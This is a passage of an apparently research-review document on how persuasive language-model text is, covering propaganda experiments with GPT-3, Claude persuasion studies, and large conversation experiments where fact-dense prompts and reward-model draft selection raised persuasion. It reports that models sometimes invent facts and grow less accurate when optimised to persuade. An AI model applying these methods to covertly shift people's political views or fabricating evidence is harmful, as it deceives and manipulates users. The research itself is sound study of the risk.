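If one judge finds the rewrite heavily more persuasive and two find it moderately more persuasive, the score is (−3 − 2 − 2) / 3, or about −2.3. A score near zero can mean that the two texts are similarly persuasive or that the judges disagreed. The judges' agreement was 0.61, considerably better than that of Da San Martino and colleagues' annotators, although the two studies measured agreement differently. The judges probably agreed more because choosing between two texts is easier than finding and naming techniques.

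Pauli and colleagues then trained a program to predict these scores and used it to test five models on 200 new texts. All five could make a text sound more persuasive or less so. In the human comparisons, people recognised the toned-down versions more reliably than the strengthened ones. This may be because the researchers had deliberately chosen originals that were already persuasive, which left less room to strengthen them.

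Models told only to paraphrase a text usually made it less persuasive. People who checked a batch of Llama 3's plain paraphrases preferred the originals by an average of 1.13, slightly more than "marginally". The effect might not have appeared with bland originals, which contain little rhetoric for a paraphrase to remove.

The role given to Llama 3 affected how persuasive its rewrites were. As a tabloid journalist, the model tended to make a text more persuasive even when asked only to paraphrase it. It used much less persuasive language as a journalist on a scientific magazine. When it played right-wing politicians, its language was more persuasive the more extreme the role. A user who assigns a role can therefore get more persuasive language without asking for it. Pauli and colleagues studied only style and did not check whether the rewrites contained invented facts.

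### Asking for one kind of argument

Ji and colleagues tested whether models can use or avoid causal, empirical, emotional or moral arguments when told to, using simulated debates on 146 controversial topics. Another model checked each contribution and could send it back for revision up to twice, so the models may have done better than they would have with a single request.

The debates produced 11,420 short arguments. GPT-4o rated how strongly each argument used the four strategies, and 355 people rated a sample. Both gave a strategy much higher ratings when the model had to use it than when the model had to avoid it. Individual people agreed poorly with each other, with an agreement score of 0.15 for ratings on a five-point scale and 0.32 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The difference was still clear because the researchers averaged at least three people's ratings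 of each argument, which cancels out some of the noise but would not remove a bias that all the raters shared.

GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the average human rating, compared with 0.33 for a typical individual's ratings, which makes automatic labelling attractive for large studies. But the label "empirical" covers anything an argument presents as evidence, so a model told to argue empirically can comply by inventing a statistic.

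Models told to persuade emotionally may still use the language of reasoning. In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), they could produce text with greater cognitive complexity than models told to persuade rationally.

### An early comparison with human arguments

Before these studies, Carrasco-Farré's *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (2024) compared human arguments with ones by Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The arguments came from an Anthropic experiment in which the human and model arguments persuaded readers about equally.

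Claude's arguments were harder to read than those written by people. A formula based on sentence and word length put them at a reading level of about 13 years of schooling, compared with 12 for the human ones. Claude's arguments also had a more varied vocabulary and more moral language, with an average of 12.1 moral terms compared with 9.9. Claude favoured words such as "suffering", "dignity" and "protect", while people more often wrote "love" and "country". Even when told to rely on logical reasoning, Claude used more moral language than people did. When allowed to invent facts, it wrote more about harm and cheating.

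Carrasco-Farré found no difference in emotional tone, but the measure is weak. It adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative words, so an argument with twenty joyful words and twenty equally strong angry ones would score the same as one with no emotional words. The differences the paper did find may also be less certain than its statistics suggest. Its data consist of readers' responses, and several readers saw the same argument. All the word counts in the paper are multiples of three, which suggests that Carrasco-Farré counted each argument three times.

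The paper is now mainly of historical interest as a study of one early model, but it showed that a model's arguments can be as persuasive as people's while differing in style. This makes it hard to say which features of the style affect persuasion, if any do. Carrasco-Farré suggests, for instance, that difficult sentences might have put some readers off Claude's arguments while moral language won others over.

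### Arguments tried on a simulated sceptic

Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, took their categories from sociological research on how people relate to one another. They told Meta's Llama 2 to convince a climate sceptic by using one of nine social dimensions, including knowledge (facts and ideas), trust (relying on others), support (warmth and encouragement) and status (appreciation or admiration). A separate program confirmed that the arguments reflected every intended dimension except power.

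Another copy of Llama 2 played the sceptic. It read one argument, replied, and then reported whether it had changed its mind. The researchers ran 100 such conversations for each dimension at each level of stubbornness. Arguments based on trust or support convinced a moderately stubborn sceptic more than half the time, those based on status did so about 40% of the time, and those based on knowledge ranked fourth. Arguments that appealed to a shared identity or expressed conflict convinced it less often than arguments written without instructions about style.

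People had different preferences. Breum and colleagues showed human judges pairs of arguments and asked which was more convincing. They turned the choices into a strength *p* for each dimension, such that the chance of dimension *i* beating dimension *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

If knowledge had a strength of 3 and trust a strength of 1, for example, people would choose the knowledge argument over the trust argument three times out of four. In the actual results, knowledge ranked first by a wide margin, and status, trust and support also ranked above the remaining dimensions. Arguments written without any instruction about style also did well, probably because they closely resembled the knowledge arguments.

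So a propagandist who tested messages only on a simulated reader might choose warmth when people would prefer facts. The two tests differed somewhat, though. The judges saw only arguments that had already convinced the simulated sceptic, so they read only the knowledge arguments that had worked on it. They also chose the better of two arguments, and nobody measured whether their own views on climate change had moved. Length may also have mattered, since the dimensions that did best with the simulated sceptic produced longer arguments.

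Later studies disagree on which social appeals models favour. *I understand your perspective* (2026) compared three older models with users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models relied heavily on trust, which was rare in the successful human comments, and put more social dimensions into each message. But *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites research in which models appealed more to logic and people more to support and trust. The models, instructions and labels vary so much between studies that neither pattern can safely be generalised.

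### From techniques to readers

Jose and colleagues suggest that emotional, exaggerated language and appeals to national pride may explain why machine-written propaganda can be so persuasive. Their study cannot test this, because counting techniques measures how closely a model followed its instructions, not whether its text persuaded readers.

Ji and colleagues tested how much labels for the four strategies help predict an argument's persuasiveness. They trained a program to predict how persuasive people had found the arguments in five existing collections, first from the text alone and then from the text and the labels. In the largest collection, with about 30,000 arguments, adding the labels raised the correlation between predictions and human judgements from 0.50 to 0.52. The average improvement across the five collections was about 0.03. The labels may have added little because the program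 could already pick up much of what they describe from the text. Still, the small gain fits Blumenau and Lauderdale's finding that arguments of the same type differ greatly in strength.

GPT-4o's frequent appeals to fear could make its articles more persuasive, less persuasive or neither, because the effects of threats varied widely in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review.

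## Experiments with single machine-written messages

In the first large experiments with machine-written messages, participants read one short text and answered a question straight afterwards. The experiments tested models released between 2020 and early 2024, so their results are now dated. One is still valuable because it compared a model's articles with propaganda published by real campaigns.

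### GPT-3 against real covert propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) started from six short English articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned campaigns from Russia or Iran. One article claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Several of the six claims were false or debatable.

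The researchers had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic and discarded drafts only for being too long or too short. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person gave an opinion on four of the claims, chosen at random, without reading anything about them. These answers served as the control. They then read a propaganda article on each of the other two topics and gave an opinion on its claim.

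| What people had read on the topic | Agreed or strongly agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| A GPT-3 article that made the intended point | 45.6% |
| A GPT-3 article written from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The original articles raised agreement by 23 points, and GPT-3's raised it by 19.1. More than half of that gap came from two of the 18 GPT-3 articles, which did not make the claim they were supposed to make. Without those two, GPT-3's effect was 21.2 points, the figure given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The effects were fairly similar across political parties, demographic groups and news habits.

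The original articles contained mistakes in English, so the researchers had a fluent speaker edit the material they gave the model. This raised agreement slightly, to 46.4%, about the same as for the real propaganda.

The last figure in the table, 52.7%, deserves much less weight. In a review with the same title as the paper, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2024) points out that discarding the articles that did worse is bound to raise the average of the rest. Suppose three articles are equally persuasive, but chance differences among their readers produce agreement of 44%, 47% and 50%. Choosing the best one afterwards gives 50%, even though it is no more persuasive than the others. The original propaganda had only one version per topic, so its figure could not be raised this way.

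A fairer test has people choose messages before anyone measures their effects. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people to read five machine-written messages each and pick the one most likely to persuade. The chosen messages moved other readers about 0.9 points more on a 0–100 scale than unselected ones did, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Having one person choose the message therefore adds little, probably less than testing messages on a sample of readers, as Blumenau and Lauderdale did.

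### What agreement with an obscure claim means

Goldstein and colleagues worried that their measure might favour GPT-3. The survey asked whether people agreed with a one-sentence summary that the researchers had written of each original article. When they edited the prompt, they gave GPT-3 that same sentence. The human propagandists could make several points and did not know which one a survey would ask about.

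As a check, the researchers asked whether the articles seemed trustworthy and well written, and readers rated GPT-3's at least as highly as the originals. That was a low standard, because only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy. This suggests that GPT-3's articles could pass unnoticed among existing propaganda, but it doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the question.

Stafford's more basic objection is that someone who has just read that Saudi Arabia will help pay for a wall may reasonably say, when asked, that it probably will. He doubts that such people would bet on the claim or change their vote because of it. Bai and colleagues cite research in which participants in online surveys seldom changed their answers to suit the researchers, which makes it less likely that people were merely being obliging. But people who sincerely accept a claim because they haven't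 heard it contradicted may still drop it once they do.

Goldstein himself expects smaller effects on elections. He told Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) that people may know little about foreign policy, whereas most voters in a two-party system have already made up their minds. A simple model of learning shows why this matters. Suppose a reader's new opinion is an average of what the reader already thought and what the article argues, and that the reader's existing knowledge counts as much as *k* articles:

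new opinion = (*k* × old opinion + article's position) / (*k* + 1)

Suppose two readers both start at 40 on a 0–100 scale and read an article that argues for 100. If the first has seen little on the subject and *k* is 5, the article moves that reader to 50. If the second has followed the subject for years and *k* is 59, the same article moves that reader only to 41. This is only an illustration, because real readers also reject articles, forget them and defend their party.

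The survey's measure of persuasion adds to the difference. Someone with no view on Saudi funding probably starts at "neither agree nor disagree" and needs to move only one step to count as persuaded, while a committed voter would have to switch candidates. So the 19-point effect doesn't conflict with Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact has zero effect in general elections.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) later used nearly the same measure to test articles about the war in Ukraine from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied other outlets' articles, and afterwards it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers randomly chose ten articles from each period and tested them on 880 Americans. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' claims. The copied articles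 did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Ten articles from each period are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the result does show that Goldstein and colleagues' main finding extends beyond articles that researchers generated for an experiment.

### Logical reasoning against a mixture of appeals

Unlike those two studies, the Anthropic experiment that supplied Carrasco-Farré's data, run in early 2024, compared different kinds of appeal. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) collected arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, two opposing claims on each of 28 topics. Five Claude models wrote some of the arguments and people wrote the others, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Altogether 3,832 people took part. Readers rated their support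 for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again.

The models wrote under four different instructions. One was to make a compelling case that would win over someone undecided or opposed. Another was to write as an expert persuader and mix *logos*, *pathos* and *ethos*. A third was to use convincing logical reasoning, and the fourth allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, but the instruction that allowed invention worked best.

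This is only limited support for reason over emotion, because the expert persuader was also supposed to use *logos*. The experiment therefore compared reasoning with a mixture that included reasoning, and no instruction asked for emotion alone. The texts were mixed too, since Carrasco-Farré found that Claude used more moral language than people did even when told to rely on logic. The safest reading is that asking these models to display rhetorical skill made their messages no more persuasive than asking them for good reasons.

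Only three people rated each argument. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation *s*, the margin of error for the average of *n* people is roughly

2 × *s* / √*n*

With an *s* of 1 point, an average from three readers has a margin of error of more than a point either way. Most participants in the experiment moved by one point or not at all, so the score for a single argument is nearly useless. The company's post presents a human argument and a Claude argument as equally persuasive, but that comparison is based on six people. The averages for each model under each instruction are much more reliable, because each covers 56 claims and 168 ratings and so has a margin of about 0.15 points.

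The control condition is a more serious weakness. To see whether people change their answers for no good reason, the researchers showed them arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly anyone changed their answer. But people already know these facts, so their answers were unlikely to change. Someone asked about ethical guidelines for space exploration may never have thought about the subject, and their answer could drift even without an argument. A control group for the policy questions would have measured that drift. Since the drift should be similar whichever argument people read, this problem affects the size of the effects more than the ranking of the instructions.

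Durmus and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as content moderation and space ethics. This makes differences between instructions easier to detect, but leaves open whether logical reasoning would keep its lead on abortion or gun control, where most readers have already heard the main arguments.

### How readers pictured the author

Bai and colleagues tested persuasion on divisive subjects in three experiments in November and December 2022. In total, 4,829 Americans read either a persuasive message or, as a control, an unrelated one, for example about the history of skiing. The persuasive messages came from GPT-3, its successor GPT-3.5 or members of the public competing for a $100 bonus.

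The models' messages increased support for a ban on smoking in public places by 3.6 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 3.4 for the human-written ones. For a ban on assault weapons, the models' messages increased support by 1.8 points and the human-written ones by 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the third experiment, which had no human-written messages, the model's messages moved opinion by about 3.2 points on four other policies, including a carbon tax.

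An analysis of the two bans found that the models' messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans. This fits poorly with Coppock's finding that both sides usually move by similar amounts. But the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and it covered only two policies.

Readers also rated the person they imagined had written the message. They rated the author of a machine-written message 3 to 4 points out of 100 better informed and more logical than the author of a human-written one, and 7 points less angry. In the experiment on assault weapons, they rated human authors 9 points higher for vivid storytelling. About 94% of those who read a machine-written message in that experiment thought a human had written it, so these impressions came from the text and not from ideas about machines.

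The models had a small lead in being informed and logical, which is close to practical wisdom on Aristotle's list. Readers' ratings of how moral and how warm the authors were, which are closer to virtue and goodwill, showed no clear difference.

A word count supports the readers' impressions. The models' messages scored much higher than people's on an index of analytical language and almost never contained "I", while people more often wrote from personal experience. The two sets of messages did not differ clearly in emotional tone.

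Bai and colleagues report statistics that are roughly consistent with the models persuading through reason and the people through stories, but they warn against relying on these statistics. The researchers did not randomly assign which readers found an author logical, so readers who already liked the conclusion, or whom the message had just persuaded, may have rated its author as logical for that reason. The models' messages were also longer, at 237 words on average against 200, so they had room for more evidence.

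### What later models changed

Earlier experiments compared GPT-3 and the early Claude models mostly with amateurs. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human persuasion experts. In an experiment with 4,955 people on divisive American issues, GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' messages and did better on some issues. Telling the model to write as a supporter of a political party made no significant difference.

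Durmus and colleagues found that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before, which suggested that the trend might continue. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much size alone increases persuasiveness. They used 24 models of very different sizes to write 720 messages on ten American policy issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each doubling in size was associated with about 0.9 points more, and the best-fitting curve was even flatter, implying that a model ten times the size they estimated for the largest ones would gain less than one point.

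The likely reason is that small models sometimes strayed from the task, as GPT-3 did in two articles. They wrote incoherently, wandered off the topic or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers allowed for this, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. The best models already did the basic task perfectly, so they had no room to improve on it. The length of the messages, their readability and their share of moral or emotional words did not reliably predict persuasiveness either. This analysis compared only 24 models and was done after the fact, so it could have missed modest effects. Still, it does not support the idea that models persuade by using more emotional language.

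The messages' effect in the experiment also depended heavily on the issue. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fairly small effect on opinions about affirmative action and a much larger one on opinions about privatising veterans' healthcare, which fewer people argue about.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The difference was 0.02 on a scale like *d*, or about half a point out of 100 if answers have a standard deviation of 25. Results varied widely between studies, and five of the 12 comparisons involved conversations instead of single messages.

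Results from newer single-message experiments tend to favour the models. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than those by writers with a background in behavioural science and those by ordinary Americans. Participants could donate part of a real bonus of only ten cents. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that machine-written policy messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points. That is several times what Bai and colleagues measured with GPT-3, but the policies and messages differed, so the newer model may not account for the whole difference. Even GPT-4.5 is several generations old by late 2026. Models have outperformed human persuaders most clearly in conversations.

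### One reading of one text

Goldstein and colleagues think their experiment probably understates what a propagandist could achieve. A model can produce many articles that make the same claim in different words, and people tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. But ten articles can't have ten times the effect of one, because agreement can't rise by 19 points with each article, and the tenth may bore readers or make them suspicious. Outside a survey, readers may also see a reply. Measuring the effect of repetition would require giving some people one article and others several over a period of weeks, then surveying both groups again later.

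Goldstein, Durmus, Bai and their colleagues also did not vary who seemed to have sent the message. Judging by Hovland and Weiss's results, a machine-written article might be less persuasive on an unknown website than in a university's survey, and more persuasive when a friend passes it on. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), whose results came from conversations between strangers, similarly cautions that a model that persuades people better than a stranger does may not do better than a doctor or friend they already trust.

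Simon's point about getting people's attention applies to articles too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than its effect on each of them. An article that moves 1,000 readers by 20 points has a smaller total effect on opinion than one that moves 100,000 readers by 4 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that getting a text in front of people often costs more than writing it, and writing the text more cheaply does not reduce that cost.

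## Experiments with conversations: which instructions change attitudes

In a conversation, a model can answer a particular person's objections, which an article cannot do, and it has more time to argue. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested what makes such conversations persuasive, with 19 models and 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each conversation was about one of 707 political positions, on subjects from immigration to mortgage rates.

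Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

### Eight instructions

For each conversation, the researchers chose one of eight instructions at random. Most of them came from earlier research on persuasion.

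| Strategy | What the model had to do | Where the idea appears in earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and a lot of evidence | Coppock's experiments on political information |
| Storytelling | Build a narrative and share personal experiences | Green and Brock's experiments on absorbing stories |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar people | The bandwagon device |
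| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values | Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's advice to start from what an audience accepts |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing | Door-to-door campaigning |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical elements from debates in the British parliament | Blumenau and Lauderdale's 14 elements |
| Free choice | Use any, all or none of the strategies above | None |
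| Plain | Simply be as persuasive as possible | None |

The information strategy was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction, which gave the models no advice on how to persuade. The second-best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which researchers had developed specifically to change minds about politics, did worse than the plain instruction.

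This agrees with O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of human-written messages, in which giving more evidence was one of only two choices that could be expected to help almost every time. But the experiment tested the strategies only as these models carried them out. A model has no personal experiences to share, so it has to make them up or tell someone else's. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may also find a machine less empathetic than a human canvasser. And if a model uses the first few of seven exchanges to listen, it has fewer left for arguments.

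None of the eight instructions isolated fear or the authority of experts, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the three classical appeals, though it does rank facts above several emotional and social approaches. A model told to use information may well cite experts, and some of the effect could come from their authority.

### Claim density

To find out why the information strategy worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Claim density is the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. "The wall will cost four million pounds" counts as one, while "We owe it to our children" does not. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

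The researchers then grouped the conversations by instruction and compared the averages. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more agreement, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The information instruction produced the most claims. Under this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others.

The rate gives a simple prediction for any two sets of conversations:

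predicted difference in effect = 0.30 × difference in number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be under the most favourable conditions. They trained a program to predict which combinations of model, instruction and training would move opinion most, and examined the 500 conversations it ranked highest. The program ranked each conversation without using its result, which avoids the flaw Stafford found in picking out Goldstein and colleagues' best GPT-3 articles after the results were known. The top 500 conversations moved opinion by an average of 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims overall.

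0.30 × (22.1 − 5.6) = 0.30 × 16.5 ≈ 5.0 points

15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5 points

The number of claims predicts about three-quarters of the difference. The true rate is plausibly between 0.23 and 0.38 points per claim, which puts the prediction between 3.8 and 6.3 points. Even 6.3 points is slightly less than the actual difference, so something else probably contributed. In the version that *Science* accepted, Hackenburg and colleagues give 22.5 claims instead of 22.1, which raises the prediction by only 0.1 points.

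The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, so this does not prove that claims cause persuasion. An instruction to give facts might also make a reply longer or more confident, or lead the model to answer a question directly where another instruction would lead it to offer sympathy. Direct answers tend to contain more claims, but people might be responding to the directness. The rate also depends on comparing just eight instructions, and the correlation behind it is very uncertain. The best estimate was 0.77, but values from 0.09 to 0.99 were plausible. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the number of claims at random while keeping length, tone and subject the same.

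If claims do persuade, they could do so in two ways. People may learn something new and sensibly adjust their opinion. They may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students did when nine weak arguments persuaded them more than three. Hardly anyone can check twenty claims during a nine-minute chat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants who heard more claims also felt they had learned more, but people would feel that even if the claims were false. The information instruction did make the most persuasive models less accurate.

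The advantage of giving information may also be limited to changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition.

### Choosing among drafts, imitation and tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without changing the instruction. Their most successful method used a reward model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the reward model used the conversation so far to pick the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies.

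How much this can help depends on how much the drafts differ. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points. The best of 12 drafts will then be better than an average one by about

1.6 × *s*

If *s* is 1 point, a perfect judge would gain 1.6 points per reply by choosing the best draft. If the drafts are nearly alike and *s* is 0.2, the gain is about 0.3. Writing more drafts soon stops helping much, since the best of 20 is only about 1.9 × *s* above the average. A real reward model makes mistakes, so it gains less.

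The reward model added 2.32 points to the effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.63 points to the effect of commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues think the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for choosing among them to help much. With a reward model, a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

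The table compares these gains with those from other changes. The last column gives the average effect on opinion without the change.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Asking for information instead of giving the plain instruction | 2.3 | 8.3 |
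| Training with ten times more computation (estimate) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) | 7.3 |

The largest gain in persuasiveness came from an ordinary update to GPT-4o. OpenAI changed how it trained the model between August 2024 and March 2025, though it has not said exactly how, and the newer version was considerably more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

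Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the successful methods worked by increasing the number of claims. Their figures only partly support this for the reward model, which added an average of 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain they observed. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as how well a reply answered the person's last message.

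Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the earlier experiment. One possible reason it failed is that a conversation can change a person's opinion a lot because that person was easy to persuade. A model that imitates such conversations may learn little about persuading anyone else.

The researchers tried three forms of tailoring. They gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons, fine-tuned models on conversations that included such details along with age, politics and other traits, or gave the same details to the reward model. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had also found no clear advantage when GPT-4 tailored single messages to the reader.

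Many people have worried about tailoring since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used it in the 2016 American election. Tailoring helps only if an argument that persuades one person fails to persuade another, and Coppock's results suggest that people mostly respond to political information in similar ways. In the conversation experiments, even a model given no personal details at the start can adapt to what the person writes, so the 0.43 points measure only what background information adds to that.

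### What the exchange itself adds

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o, a conversation moved opinion by 2.9 points more than a message did.

A smaller pair of experiments had found no such advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, surveyed 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about whether schoolteachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

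- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a conversation of six exchanges in which the model argued its case directly
- a conversation of the same length in the style of motivational interviewing, a method from therapy in which questions lead people to talk themselves into a change

People in the control groups read or chatted about board games.

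Argyle and colleagues had predicted that persuasiveness would increase down this list. Instead, the general message, the tailored one and the direct conversation had similar effects, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration attitudes. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points.

The two teams' results on tailoring are compatible. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would almost certainly have missed a gain of 0.43 points. But the gain of around 3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found from conversation should have shown up in the American experiments if it had been present.

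The most likely explanation is a difference in how much argument people saw. Argyle and colleagues tried to keep the substance the same across their four groups to isolate the effect of interacting. When they had a model summarise each text's core argument, the summaries overlapped heavily across the groups. If conversations persuade mainly by supplying more facts, this design would remove most of their advantage. The British comparison had the opposite weakness, because a 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the conversations lasted nine minutes and could include many more claims. Some of the extra 3 points may therefore come from reading more, not from the exchange. A fairer test would give the control readers a transcript of somebody else's conversation, so that they saw as many claims but could not reply.

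The instructions also differed, because the model in the motivational interviews was not allowed to introduce new arguments, the method that worked best in Britain. Deep canvassing, which also starts by getting people to talk, did badly in Britain too. The topics may have mattered, since most Americans have already heard plenty about immigration, whereas some of the 707 British positions must have been new to many participants. GPT-4 was also older than the models in the British comparison. Argyle and colleagues add that a longer conversation, or one with a person in the room, might have different effects, because people also respond to social pressure and to a bond with the speaker.

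The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it compared models with human persuaders. It can show whether a model's lead over people is greater in conversation, but not whether conversations persuade more than messages do. About three-quarters of the variation between its 12 comparisons reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The researchers tested whether the format, the model or the subject explained this variation, one at a time, and none clearly did. Compared with people, models did slightly better in conversations than in single messages, by 0.05 on a scale like *d*, but that difference could easily be chance.

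When Hölbling and colleagues analysed all three factors together, the advantage of conversation rose to 0.49. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, the advantage grew from about 1 point to about 12. The same analysis implied that models of the GPT-3 generation did better against people than GPT-4 models did, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have closely fitted chance patterns in the data. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, before the British results appeared, and it also missed newer comparisons such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

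### Election conversations without facts

If facts make a model persuasive, it should persuade less when it is forbidden to use them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, as part of a study of three national elections. More than 2,000 Americans, about 1,500 Canadians and about 2,100 Poles talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

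In the United States, the conversations shifted people's preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by roughly 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The shifts were largest among people who had opposed the model's candidate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shifts were also larger when the model talked about the candidate's policies rather than personality. According to Scientific American, the largest change came from a separate experiment in which 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Most voters probably had weaker opinions on that proposal than on Trump.

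In the Canadian and Polish experiments, the researchers told some of the models, chosen at random, to avoid facts and evidence. The clearest result came from Canadians who talked to a model supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The share who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points when the model could use facts and by 2.5 points when it was told to avoid them. The restriction made no clear difference to how people said they would vote when the model supported his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or either candidate in Poland.

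These experiments could have missed a moderate difference. For example, the estimated effect on voting for the Polish candidate Rafał Trzaskowski was 9.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that models persuade with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. That is a reasonable reading of their results as a whole, but the answers about voting support it in only one of four cases.

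Random assignment still makes this better evidence than the observation that persuasive conversations contain facts. An early draft of the paper, titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, covered only the United States and relied on such observations. In the peer review file, a referee objected that they were merely correlational and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The Canadian and Polish experiments partly meet that objection. But they compare a model's normal behaviour with a restricted version, and a model that must avoid every fact may become vague or evasive. It could then be less persuasive for reasons that have little to do with how well facts work.

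Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). They may well be smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an open conversation in a survey changed opinions substantially, while a chatbot that covertly promoted the same kind of view for two months barely changed them.

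### Seven newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison between the British study's information instruction and a plain one, using models released in 2025. In August and November 2025, 19,145 Americans took part in two experiments on raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

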